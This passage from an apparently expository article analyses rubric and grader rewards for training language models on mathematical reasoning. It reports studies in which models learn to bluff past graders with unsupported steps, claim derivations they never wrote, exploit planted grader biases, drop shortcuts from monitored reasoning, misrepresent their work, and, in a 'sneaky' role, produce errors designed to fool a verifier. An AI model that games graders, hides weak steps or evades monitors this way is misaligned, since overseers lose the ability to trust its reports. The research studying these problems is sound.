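The researchers trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 problems with the same settings. One copy received a final-answer reward and the other the small grader's score. They then gave each model 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem and had Gemini check the reasoning behind the right answers. The first model produced at least one solution that passed on 26.7% of the problems (about 8 of 30), and the second did so on 62.6% (about 19 of 30).

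The share with at least one right answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, also rose from about 58% to 84%. That figure means little by itself, since random guessing also does well with so many attempts.

The kinds of flaw changed too, according to Gemini's counts.

| Kind of flaw | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
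| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Harmless slips | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the extra slips to longer solutions, which have more places to go wrong. In one of their examples, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model trained on answers confused single operations with whole rounds and reversed only two rounds. It still got the right answer because every two rounds return the point to where it was. The model trained on rubrics proved and used that fact, but then made a slip in an unnecessary check, writing (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). The judge counted both solutions as flawed, although only the first lacked a necessary argument.

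### One model in three roles

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the small grader, and judged the results. The rubrics targeted the same six kinds of flaw as the judging. Training could therefore have taught the model to write solutions that Gemini in particular would score highly.

Human marks partly address this worry. People and Gemini agreed on about 88% of the solutions from each model, so Gemini did not obviously favour the one trained on its rubrics. But the human marks also show a much smaller improvement. People found flaws in 153 of the 457 solutions with right answers from the model trained on rubrics (33%), compared with 38% for the model trained on answers, and this difference could be due to chance. If both models attempted the same problems, the number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, while the number of flawed solutions with right answers stayed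 the same.

The table of flaws leaves out every solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. Mang and colleagues explain that a rubric reward can't fix a flaw the rubric misses. Excluding these solutions is reasonable for studying what the reward can influence, but it hides any flaws that the model learned to get past the rubric. The human marks include those solutions but don't show how many contained miracle steps. Rubric training may have changed the kinds of flaws more than their overall rate.

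It is also unclear how much the rubrics contributed. The small grader learned from Gemini, a much stronger model, and any reward based on Gemini's judgement might have helped. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that having Gemini score solutions directly would cost too much, at about 200 calls per problem. That estimate assumes a separate call for every step. Gemini had already scored whole solutions with the rubrics to produce the grader's training data, and scoring the same solutions without rubrics would have cost no more.

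### Combining the rubric with the answer

The main experiment replaced the answer check with the rubric score, but a developer can also combine the two. Suppose a group contains three solutions to x² − y² = 15. Solution A is the complete derivation and scores 0.95 on the rubric. Solution B skips to the right answer with the word "clearly" and scores 0.4. Solution C contains a careful derivation but a miscount at the end, which gives an answer of 4, and scores 0.7.

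One option is a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on the rubric score and one quarter on the answer, which Mang and colleagues also tried. Another is to multiply the rubric score by 1 if the answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong.

| Reward | A: sound, right | B: gap, right | C: mostly sound, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three quarters rubric, one quarter answer | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
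| Rubric times answer | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 |

With the answer-only reward, A and B both have an advantage of +0.71. The weighted average gives B −0.64 and multiplying gives it −0.13, so both methods discourage the gap when the group contains a better solution.

If the model never produces A, the group might contain only B and C. B then gets +1 and C gets −1 under all three rules, because dividing by the standard deviation scales even the small difference between 0.55 and 0.53 up to the same size as a large one. The weighted average would favour C only if the rubric had more than 77% of the weight.

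The rubric can still change which approach training favours. In an earlier example, derivations reached the right answer 70% of the time and jumps 80%, so a final-answer reward favoured jumping. Suppose that derivations score 0.95 on the rubric when they are right and 0.7 when they are wrong, and that jumps always score 0.4. Derivations then average 0.83 and jumps 0.50 under the weighted average, and 0.67 and 0.32 when the rubric score is multiplied by the final-answer reward, so both rules favour derivations.

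The two rules differ on problems the model can rarely finish. With multiplication, derivations earn more than jumps only if they are right at least 34% of the time. With the weighted average, they earn more even if they are never right, as long as they still score 0.7 on the rubric. Multiplication also gives every solution zero when every answer in a group is wrong, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues for partial credit on this basis, because it can rank bad, partial and nearly complete attempts early in training, when few succeed.

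The two rules differ in the same way on an honest unfinished solution. Suppose the solver writes, "I found two pairs and have not ruled out more," and gives no final answer. With a rubric score of 0.4, this solution gets 0.30 under the weighted average and 0 under multiplication. Under both rules, adding "The answer is 2" can only raise the reward, since a wrong guess carries no penalty. Unless the rubric has a criterion for admitting a gap, the admission scores no higher than writing "clearly" in place of the missing step.

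### Why adding up points can hide the missing part

A similar choice arises within the rubric, because when points are added up, easy criteria can make up for a hard one. Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for setting up the equation, 4 for finding both pairs, 1 for a clear conclusion and 3 for proving that there are no others. The solution with "clearly" could get 7 out of 10 without the proof. A solution that gave the whole proof but found only one of the pairs, by trial and error, might also get 7 or 8. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of passed and failed criteria can add up to the same reward.

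*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit for a group only when a solution meets all of them. If the chances of meeting each criterion are independent, then the value of improving one of them is

weight of the group × the product of the chances of meeting the others

If a model already meets two of a group's three criteria 90% of the time each, getting better at the third is worth 81% of the group's weight. If it meets those two only 10% of the time each, the same improvement is worth 1%. The rule therefore gives a strong incentive to supply the last missing piece of an argument and almost none to write down an isolated fragment. For proofs, a developer could put "finds both pairs" and "proves there are no others" in one group, so that finding the pairs alone would earn nothing. However, a model that can't yet complete a group gets little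 guidance, which is the same disadvantage as multiplying by the answer.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), a study of reasoning about images, uses a veto instead. Its rubrics list pitfalls as well as things to include, and a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the answer and the positive criteria. In mathematics, the pitfall could be claiming that there are no other solutions after testing a few cases. A solution that did this would earn nothing even with the right answer, but a sound solution would also earn nothing if the grader mistakenly confirmed a pitfall.

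### Assigning rubric scores to steps

Even with a well-designed rubric, training applies one score to every word of the solution, as it does with an answer check. This can reward wrong steps and penalize correct ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by sampling 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model and having another model judge every step. It judged 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% of the steps correct in solutions with wrong answers.

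Their method begins with a rubric written by GPT-5, which compares its own right and wrong solutions to a problem and lists what separates them. The items are steps a solution should include, mistakes it should avoid, and optional good ideas. During training, a 20-billion-parameter judge decides whether each item applies and which numbered step it concerns. The method adds up the points for each step and compares them with the points for the same-numbered step in the model's other attempts. Each word's advantage is then

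advantage from the final answer + relative rubric score of its step

Training can therefore reinforce one step less than the others, or even discourage it, in a solution with a right answer. The comparison is rough, though, because step 3 of one solution may serve the same purpose as step 2 of another.

The researchers compared this method with an ordinary rubric reward, which gives one score to the whole solution, and with DAPO, which rewards final answers. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

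| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| DAPO | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Whole-solution rubric | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Step-wise rubric | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Whole-solution rubrics beat the answer-based method by only 1 or 2 points, and assigning the scores to steps added about 3 more. The judge doesn't have to be very strong, since the smaller model still averaged 71.0% with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

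There is much less evidence about the reasoning. For each type of rubric, Xie and colleagues took one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and had a model judge every step. With step-wise rubrics, 14 of the 30 solutions had the right answer and no wrong steps, and none had the right answer with a wrong step. With whole-solution rubrics, the counts were 10 and 2 out of 29, because one solution had no readable reasoning. Differences this small could be due to chance. The test also left out the model trained with DAPO, so it can't show whether either rubric improves reasoning more than a final-answer reward does.

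Step-wise scores did reduce repetition. Models trained with whole-solution rubrics went in loops in 48.1% of their AIME 2025 solutions, for example by restarting at step 1 or correcting themselves more than 20 times, compared with 26.5% for models trained with step-wise rubrics. Xie and colleagues think the models trained with whole-solution rubrics added visible self-checks to raise their scores. However, the untrained model looped even more often, in 56.8% of its solutions, although it hardly ever used self-correction phrases.

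This method may not penalize a missing argument, because there may be no step to attach the failure to. If a solution includes the line "Clearly there are no others", the judge can attach the failed criterion to that line. If the solution goes straight from the two pairs to the answer, the judge is instructed to record that no step is relevant, so the failure lowers no step's score. When people checked 664 of the judge's decisions, they agreed with it on whether an item applied 89.3% of the time and on the step number 80.7% of the time. Those figures don't separate missing arguments from visible mistakes.

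### Rewarding whole proofs

Proof problems have no final answer to check, so the reward has to come from reading the argument. Some researchers have tried converting such problems into questions with short answers, such as finding the best constant in an inequality. *Proof-RM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student with modest competition experience, given a minute per question, guessed 84% of the answers in one such collection.

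*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used partial credit to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each problem. The schemes gave marks for intermediate results, listed claims that earn nothing without support, and set limits on the total. In one scheme, bounding a sequence was worth 4 points, showing that it repeats was worth 2, and a particular kind of incomplete argument could earn at most 5. A 20-billion-parameter model graded the proofs using these schemes.

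The finished model scored 40% on one set of olympiad proofs and 45% on another. With up to 2 million tokens per problem, it scored 57% and 63%. Scores on both sets rose during the rubric training. But the model had first learned by imitating a much larger proof-writing model, and Qu and colleagues did not compare partial credit with a plain pass or fail. The results show that a small model can learn from partial credit, but they don't show whether partial credit removes more gaps from its proofs than a stricter reward would.

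Yang and colleagues trained their own grader to read a problem and a proof and judge whether the proof is correct. They collected proofs from competitions, students and several language models, used three models to make a total of five checks on each proof, and kept only the proofs on which all five checks agreed. They also had people check samples from each combination of source, method and model, and discarded whole combinations where people and models disagreed too often. This left 20,904 labelled proofs. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many borderline proofs, including those with gaps that some checkers miss.

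The grader's own training had the same problem as final-answer training. It rewarded the grader for reaching the right verdict, even through confused or speculative reasoning. Yang and colleagues suspect that this made training collapse into repetitive, incoherent text. They added a second model to catch incoherent reasoning, and it flagged between 0.6% and 2% of the outputs in one stretch of training. They also changed the weighting of long and short outputs. With both changes, training remained stable.

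Kong and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by rewarding their proof marker for its explanation as well as its verdict. On 94 proofs not used in training, the marker trained only on verdicts caught 67% of the invalid proofs, and the one also rewarded for good explanations caught 72%.

Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter grader was 76.8% accurate on proofs labelled by people, up from 71.6% before training, and a 32-billion-parameter version reached 82.4%. The smaller grader was much weaker at catching incomplete logic, a flaw in more than half of the incorrect proofs in the test. It rejected only 56.8% of these proofs, up from 42.7%. It also picked better proofs from a set of candidates than it did before training. Yang and colleagues leave using the grader to train a proof writer to future work.

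### Accepting a proof only when every check passes

If the aim is to stop rewarding proofs with gaps, missing a gap is worse than flagging one that isn't there. One way to miss fewer gaps is to check each proof several times and accept it only if every check passes. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*.

Suppose each check has a 30% chance of detecting a particular gap and a 1% chance of rejecting a sound proof. If nine checks are independent, at least one will detect the gap 96% of the time, and all nine will pass a sound proof 91% of the time. A majority vote would reject the flawed proof only 10% of the time, less often than a single check would. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped in practice.

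Their most efficient version first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. They tested it with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 human-graded proofs, counting a proof as correct only if it had earned all 7 points. It rejected about 82% of the flawed proofs, compared with about 66% for a single check, but it also accepted fewer of the good proofs, 85.0% instead of 91.7%.

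Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of those "good" proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected. Ten contained a critical error that the human graders had missed, 6 had minor errors, and in the other 4 the model's objection was nonsense. With a weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The strict rule therefore depends on every objection it acts on being reliable.

For Kong and colleagues' marker, the eight-check rule raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight checks had been independent, the marker would have rejected nearly every invalid proof but accepted only about 19% of the valid ones. The checks must therefore mostly make the same mistakes on the same proofs. As a result, the strict rule rejects few additional valid proofs, but further checks by the same model will miss many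 of the same gaps.

In training, the benefit would also depend on how often the model writes valid proofs. Suppose 20 of its 100 proofs are valid. At its single-check rates, the marker would accept about 16 valid proofs and 18 invalid ones. If all eight checks had to pass, it would accept about 16 valid proofs and 12 invalid ones, so more than 40% of the rewarded proofs would still be invalid. An incomplete proof that the marker rejected would earn nothing, however much of the argument it contained.

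## Can grading the reasoning teach models to hide weak steps?

All of these graders miss some gaps, and a model trained against a grader can gain from the ones it misses.

Suppose a solver can't prove that x² − y² = 15 has only two solutions in positive integers, the proof is worth 3 points, and the grader notices a missing proof 60% of the time. Writing "Clearly there are no others" loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points on average, while writing "I have not ruled out more" loses all 3 because the solver has pointed out the gap. In general, if the proof is worth m points and the grader notices its absence with probability b, bluffing loses bm points on average and admitting the gap loses m, so bluffing scores better whenever b is less than 1. A final-answer reward deducts nothing for either.

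A 60% detection rate is realistic. Yang and colleagues' smaller proof grader rejected 56.8% of the proofs with incomplete logic.

Training can teach a model to hide gaps in its reasoning even if the model has no plan to deceive. Suppose that 100 of its solutions contain gaps, and that the grader always catches 60 of them and always misses the other 40. Training makes the gaps that the grader catches rarer and the gaps it misses more common, so the share it catches falls from 60% towards zero, although the grader hasn't changed. Real graders have consistent blind spots too. When Kong and colleagues' grader checked the same proofs repeatedly, it mostly made the same mistakes. Training might instead lead the model to replace some of the 60 flawed solutions with complete arguments, as the grader is meant to encourage. The result depends largely on whether the model finds the missing argument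 before it finds wording that gets past the grader.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses a similar trade-off for AI agents that earn a reward for completing a task and lose some of it when an imperfect monitor detects a broken safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases the average reward, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle, and more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't solve the underlying problem. Likewise, with the missing proof, raising b from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the loss from bluffing from 1.8 points to 2.7, which is still less than the loss from admitting the gap.

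### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why the company does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and produced no released model.

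During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But its solutions showed 26% more signs of shortcuts, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start would change as follows.

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
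| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. This is compatible with the 61% fall in vocabulary, because a model that discusses a shortcut in one sentence instead of five still mentions it. Anyone who judged the penalty by vocabulary alone would have thought it was working well.

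Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change in wording. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the 26% rise, since a model may take more shortcuts just because they earn reward.

The penalty resembled Instructor 5's marking of the two stone solutions, under which a student could gain by deleting a flawed explanation. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by not writing about it. The resemblance is only partial, because a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the reward is different from a gap in a proof. The figures also don't show whether the model still had usable information about the shortcuts it left out, so they show that it omitted them under pressure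 but not that it concealed them in the strict sense.

Grading the reasoning sometimes helps. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one model read another's reasoning during coding tasks, and found that this could catch reward hacking far better than checking actions and outputs alone. Adding such a monitor to the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents. However, the researchers report this benefit only under light optimization, and warn that such rewards risk promoting obfuscation.

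### Claims in place of derivations

A grader can also reward a solution for claiming to contain an argument. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL* when they used rubric rewards to train models on scientific questions, some of which asked for derivations.

The researchers prepared the models in two ways before the rubric training. In one, the model imitated complete answers by a larger teacher model, which had seen the rubric and been told to score as high as possible on it. In the other, the model wrote its own answers, and training moved its choice of each next token towards the choice the teacher would have made with access to the rubric. Both versions then trained with the same kind of reward and the same grader.

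After 600 steps of rubric training, the researchers searched the responses for claims that they were correct or met the rubric. They had the grader rescore the flagged responses and told it not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each required piece of content.

| Preparation | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
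| Matching the teacher's next-token choices | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

In one flagged response to a physics question, the model described a derivation as complete, factual and well organized but didn't supply it, and the grader gave it full marks. The other model's response gave formulas and got 0.648. This is a more extreme case than the bare stone solution, because the grader accepted a claim that the reasoning was there as evidence that it was.

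The regrading probably exaggerates how much the preparation mattered. Responses without a flagged phrase kept their original scores, so the second model's average could hardly have fallen, whatever its other responses contained. The researchers also had a different grader apply a strict procedure to every response on a separate set of questions. The model that had learned next-token choices still scored higher, but only by 0.735 to 0.682 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 to 0.815 for a 7-billion-parameter one. That grader removed credit more cautiously, only when it had high confidence that a response made claims in place of content.

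Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers contained some claims of compliance, which the model copied and the reward then reinforced. Changing the teacher's instructions didn't solve the problem. When they asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximize the score, the trained model increasingly wrote outlines of what an answer should contain. By step 896, a simple search flagged 42.6% of responses as outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

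The inflated scores also weakened the training signal. In the first experiment, all eight responses to a question received full marks in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, the rubric rewarded a real derivation no more than a claimed one, just as a final-answer reward does when every answer is right.

### What a known bias does to training

Graders usually have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases on purpose. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on health questions and on instruction-following tasks. The reward was

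J + 0.5b

where J is an ordinary rubric score and b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a certain format, blessings and self-praise. Because the researchers recorded J separately, they could see when a higher reward no longer meant a better response.

In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its reward kept rising while J levelled off or fell. Self-praise did the most damage on the tests closest to the training tasks. On both the health test and the instruction-following test, the model scored lower after training with the bonus for self-praise than before training. Its health score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. The corresponding instruction-following scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

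The model took 460 and 478 training steps to start exploiting the bonus for self-praise, but only 68 to 116 to start exploiting the bonuses for certain words or for blessings. Early in training, self-praise appeared more often in poor responses than in good ones, while the other two features had little to do with quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues propose that when a feature often accompanies good work, training on that work makes the feature more common too, so the model finds the bonus sooner.

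If so, a grader's preference for confident wording might be especially easy to exploit in mathematics. A solver who has finished a proof tends to write confidently, so words such as "clearly" and "therefore" may already accompany sound solutions. The experiment included neither mathematics nor a planted bias towards confident steps.

### A grader trained against deliberate deception

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to make a grader harder to fool by training a model to fool it. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems.

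They first trained a model with a plain final-answer reward. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution, not just its answer, was correct. The contractors reliably judged solutions the model wrote before training, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, especially for questions the model often got wrong. A reader with 45 seconds will struggle with a long solution even if every step in it is sound, so the result shows that the solutions became harder to check quickly but doesn't show that they contained more gaps.

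In the main experiment, a small grader learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, and a much larger model wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for right answers that convinced the grader. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for wrong answers that convinced the grader. If v is the grader's score for a solution minus the average for its batch, the reward was

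- v, if v is positive and the answer suits the role
- −v, if v is positive and the answer does not suit the role
- −1, if v is zero or negative

A correct answer in the helpful role therefore earned −1 if the grader rated the solution no more convincing than average. After each round, the researchers added the new solutions to the grader's training data, then trained a fresh grader and writer.

Another version of the reward, which worked worse, gave a fixed −2 for an answer that did not suit the role and the grader's score otherwise. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the grader could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

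With the first reward, sneaky solutions from early rounds contained several obvious mistakes, while those from later rounds often had a small flaw in otherwise sound work, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. When GPT-4 scored small portions of each solution, the average score rose from round to round, but the lowest stayed very low, so each solution still contained a detectable flaw. The contractors also got worse at spotting wrong solutions, though this finding came from a pilot study whose design may have been flawed. A reward for convincing a grader can evidently teach a model to produce errors that are harder to see, at least when the model is explicitly rewarded for wrong answers.

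By the last round, contractors could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the original model's solutions, and the model was substantially more accurate than before training. It was still less accurate than the model trained only on final answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that the gap may be avoidable, because they made the model reason in the same text that it had to keep readable.

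This method doesn't directly penalize gaps in solutions with right answers. The grader learned from final answers alone, so "Clearly there are no others. The answer is 2" would count as a correct solution. But the sneaky role could make that wording less convincing to the grader. A sneaky solution might give the pair (8, 7) and conclude, "Clearly there are no others. The answer is 1." Once the grader has trained on solutions that use "clearly" before both right and wrong answers, the word no longer helps it predict whether an answer is right. It has to rely on lines it can check, so the helpful role benefits from including them.

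This should work only if the grader can't easily solve the problem itself, and the results fit that. Training was effective when the grader's initial training had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computation as the writer's. When the two were equally large, the writer became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues explain this differently, suggesting that a writer can more easily predict the mistakes of a grader like itself. A grader ten thousand times smaller than the writer made training unstable, perhaps because it could not check the solutions at all.

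### Requiring quoted support

A grader that has to quote the text that earns each point shouldn't give a point when it can't find the argument, because it has nothing to quote.

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested this by regrading the flagged responses. The grader's new instructions lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422. Removing credit when a quotation was missing, or was only a heading or a request for an answer, lowered it only a little further, to 0.404. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new instructions. Those instructions included both the demand for quotations and the warning about empty claims, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

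Quoting is less useful when the solution contains a sentence that only looks like support. If a rubric gives 3 points for proving that there are only two pairs, a grader could quote "Clearly there are no others." The quotation would pass a check that it appears in the solution, but the grader would still have to decide whether it is an argument. Quoting still makes that decision easier to review, because a second reader can look at one line instead of the whole solution.

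The researchers used the stricter grading to measure their models, not to train them, so the experiment doesn't show what a model trained against that grading would learn. The model might learn to write real derivations, or to write sentences that look more like derivations when quoted.

### Retraining the grader on new failures

When a model finds a way past its grader, developers can add the resulting solutions to the grader's training data. The best evidence that this helps comes from the game with two roles. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate models only to fool the graders, and these models generally needed more training to fool graders from later rounds. After the first round, no attack on a grader a hundredth of the writer's size succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A grader a thousandth of the writer's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round.

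The researchers also tried a simpler scheme without roles. They trained a model only on the grader's score until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then retrained the grader on the model's right and wrong solutions and repeated the process. The grader generally became harder to fool, but the contractors were no better at judging the solutions. This result, also from a pilot study with design flaws, suggests that a grader can become more reliable without the solutions becoming easier for people to check.

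In both schemes, the researchers could find solutions the grader had wrongly accepted by comparing them with known final answers. This comparison doesn't reveal a hidden gap in a proof or a missing argument behind a right answer, so someone has to find the gap in the reasoning. If the grader misses it and nobody else looks, the solution goes into the next round's training data as a good example.

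Developers also have to notice when a model begins to exploit the grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues compared several automatic detectors on the six of their runs in which a model successfully exploited the grader. Monitors that examined one training step at a time missed the exploitation in three runs. An agent that compared early responses with later ones detected it in all six, and on average placed its start within 20 steps of the researchers' estimate. Repeated self-praise is presumably easier to spot this way than a gradual rise in unsupported mathematical steps. The agent only detects exploitation and does not change the reward.

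### Leaving the private working ungraded

Developers can grade only the submitted solution, not the private reasoning. The model can then write down doubts and failed attempts without losing marks, but the submission must still contain a complete argument. Google's comparison run supports this policy, since mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant when the reasoning was not visible. However, it was a single small run and did not measure gaps in proofs.

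Pressure on the submission could still affect the working. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, and an attempt normally includes both texts. Suppose a model makes two attempts at x² − y² = 15 and fails to rule out further pairs in either. In the first, the model notes the doubt in its working and admits the gap in its submission. In the second, it never mentions the doubt in its working and concludes its submission with "clearly". If the grader scores the second attempt higher, training reinforces its working too, although the grader never read it. Doubts could then become rarer in the working because they tend to lead to honest, low-scoring submissions.

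Baum's theoretical analysis similarly concludes that training can favour motivated reasoning (arguing towards a convenient conclusion) even when the reward does not evaluate the reasoning directly. However, Google's comparison is some evidence that the effect can be small in practice. An experiment could test for the effect by grading only the submissions, with a grader known to miss certain gaps, and tracking how often the working mentions those gaps during training.

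Models may also differ in how easily they could keep a doubt out of their written reasoning. Cheng reports, from a benchmark designed to measure control over written reasoning, that Gemini models generally have more of it than OpenAI's models do, though this doesn't show that they use it to hide anything.

Even ungraded reasoning may not reveal why a submission is misleading. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game*, mainly about DeepSeek v4 Pro, describes models that misrepresented the work they had done. Their reasoning often contained no plan to deceive. In a typical example, the model wrote only that it would now summarize what it had done. The post leaves open whether the models misrepresented their work intentionally or out of habit. It also found that models that cheated more on tasks were more likely to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, which may point to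 a general tendency to bluff. If a model asserts a weak step out of habit, its reasoning may express no doubt that a monitor could detect.

Kirchner and colleagues propose using one model to solve the problem as accurately as possible and a second to turn its working into a proof that others can check. Training only the second model on the proof's score would not directly train the first to leave doubts out of its working. The researchers have not tested this arrangement. The second model could still omit a doubt that appears in the working, but a checker with access to both texts could find the omission by comparing them.

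## Can a reward pay models for admitting gaps?

In the earlier example, a solver who admitted the missing proof lost 3 points, while one who bluffed lost 1.8 on average. A reward could reverse this by giving some credit for the admission. Shao and colleagues used such a reward to train DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes olympiad proofs.

### A grader, a second grader and a self-assessment

Shao and colleagues first built the grader. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of the proofs 1, 0.5 or 0 on the scale described earlier. The grader learned to read a proof, list its flaws and give a score. If its report followed the required format, it earned

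1 − |grader's score − experts' score|

Like the reward for Yang and colleagues' grader, this one did not depend on the reasoning behind the verdict, so a grader that correctly gave a flawed proof 0 earned full reward even if the flaws it listed did not exist. The researchers trained a second grader, again on experts' scores, to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating of its report. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores stayed as accurate. However, the second grader produced these ratings, so some of the rise could mean only that the first grader had learned to write reports that satisfied it.

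The second grader checks only whether the flaws listed in a report are real. Its instructions are to accept the analysis in a report that finds no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors. A grader that misses a gap therefore loses reward only because its score differs from the experts'.

When the researchers asked the proof writer to assess its own work, it tended to call proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws in them. It could improve a proof after outside criticism, but it judged its own proofs less strictly than the grader did. So the researchers required the writer to follow each proof with a self-assessment, in which it analysed the key or doubtful steps, reported any flaws, and scored the proof on the grader's scale.

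### What an honest assessment earns

If the output has the right format, the writer's reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives its own proof, and m is the second grader's rating of that self-assessment. The table shows the most the writer can earn when m is 1.

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
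|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

For any given proof, the model that wrote it gets the highest reward when its self-assessment matches the grader's. If the proof is worthless, the model gets 0.24 for rating it worthless and 0 for rating it perfect. A sound proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so a model that finds a gap still gains far more by filling it than by reporting it.

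The self-assessment can matter most on problems the model can't solve. Suppose the grader gives all four proofs in a group a score of 0. If the reward were the proof score alone, every advantage would be zero. But if two of the proofs admit failure and two claim success, the first two get a reward of 0.24 and the others get 0. After normalization, the advantages are +1 and −1, so training pushes the model towards honest assessments as strongly as if the rewards had been 1 and 0.

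The writer can't gain by failing on purpose and admitting it, because that earns only 0.24. If it makes a real attempt and predicts failure, it earns 0.24 if the proof fails and 0.76 if it succeeds. This depends on the proof having the larger weight. With the weights reversed, a deliberate failure would earn 0.76, while a real attempt with an even chance of success would average 0.50 if the writer couldn't tell whether it had succeeded.

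### When the grader misses the gap

The reward compares the self-assessment with the grader's score, which may be wrong. Suppose the writer has found both solutions to x² − y² = 15 but can't rule out others. The grader gives the proof 0 if it notices the gap, which happens 60% of the time, and 1 otherwise.

| Wording in the proof | Self-assessment | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Clearly there are no others" | claims the proof is sound | 0.40 |
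| "Clearly there are no others" | admits the gap | 0.45 |
| Admits the gap | admits the gap | 0.24 |

In the self-assessment, the writer now gets a higher reward for admitting the gap than for denying it, which is an improvement on a plain proof score. But the writer does best by keeping the word "clearly" in the proof, because the grader scores the proof without reading the self-assessment. A reader may therefore miss the gap unless they also read the self-assessment.

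When the grader misses a gap and gives the proof 1, a model that truthfully scores its own proof 0 gets no reward for the self-assessment. If the grader misses the gap more than half the time, denying it earns more reward on average than admitting it. The model therefore learns to predict the grader's score, even when that score is wrong.

Those blind spots can also get into the grader's training data. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with automatic ones. They collected many grader reports on each proof and had the second grader check whether the reported flaws were real. If it confirmed none, the proof got the label 1. They say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures.

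### Competition results and a missing comparison

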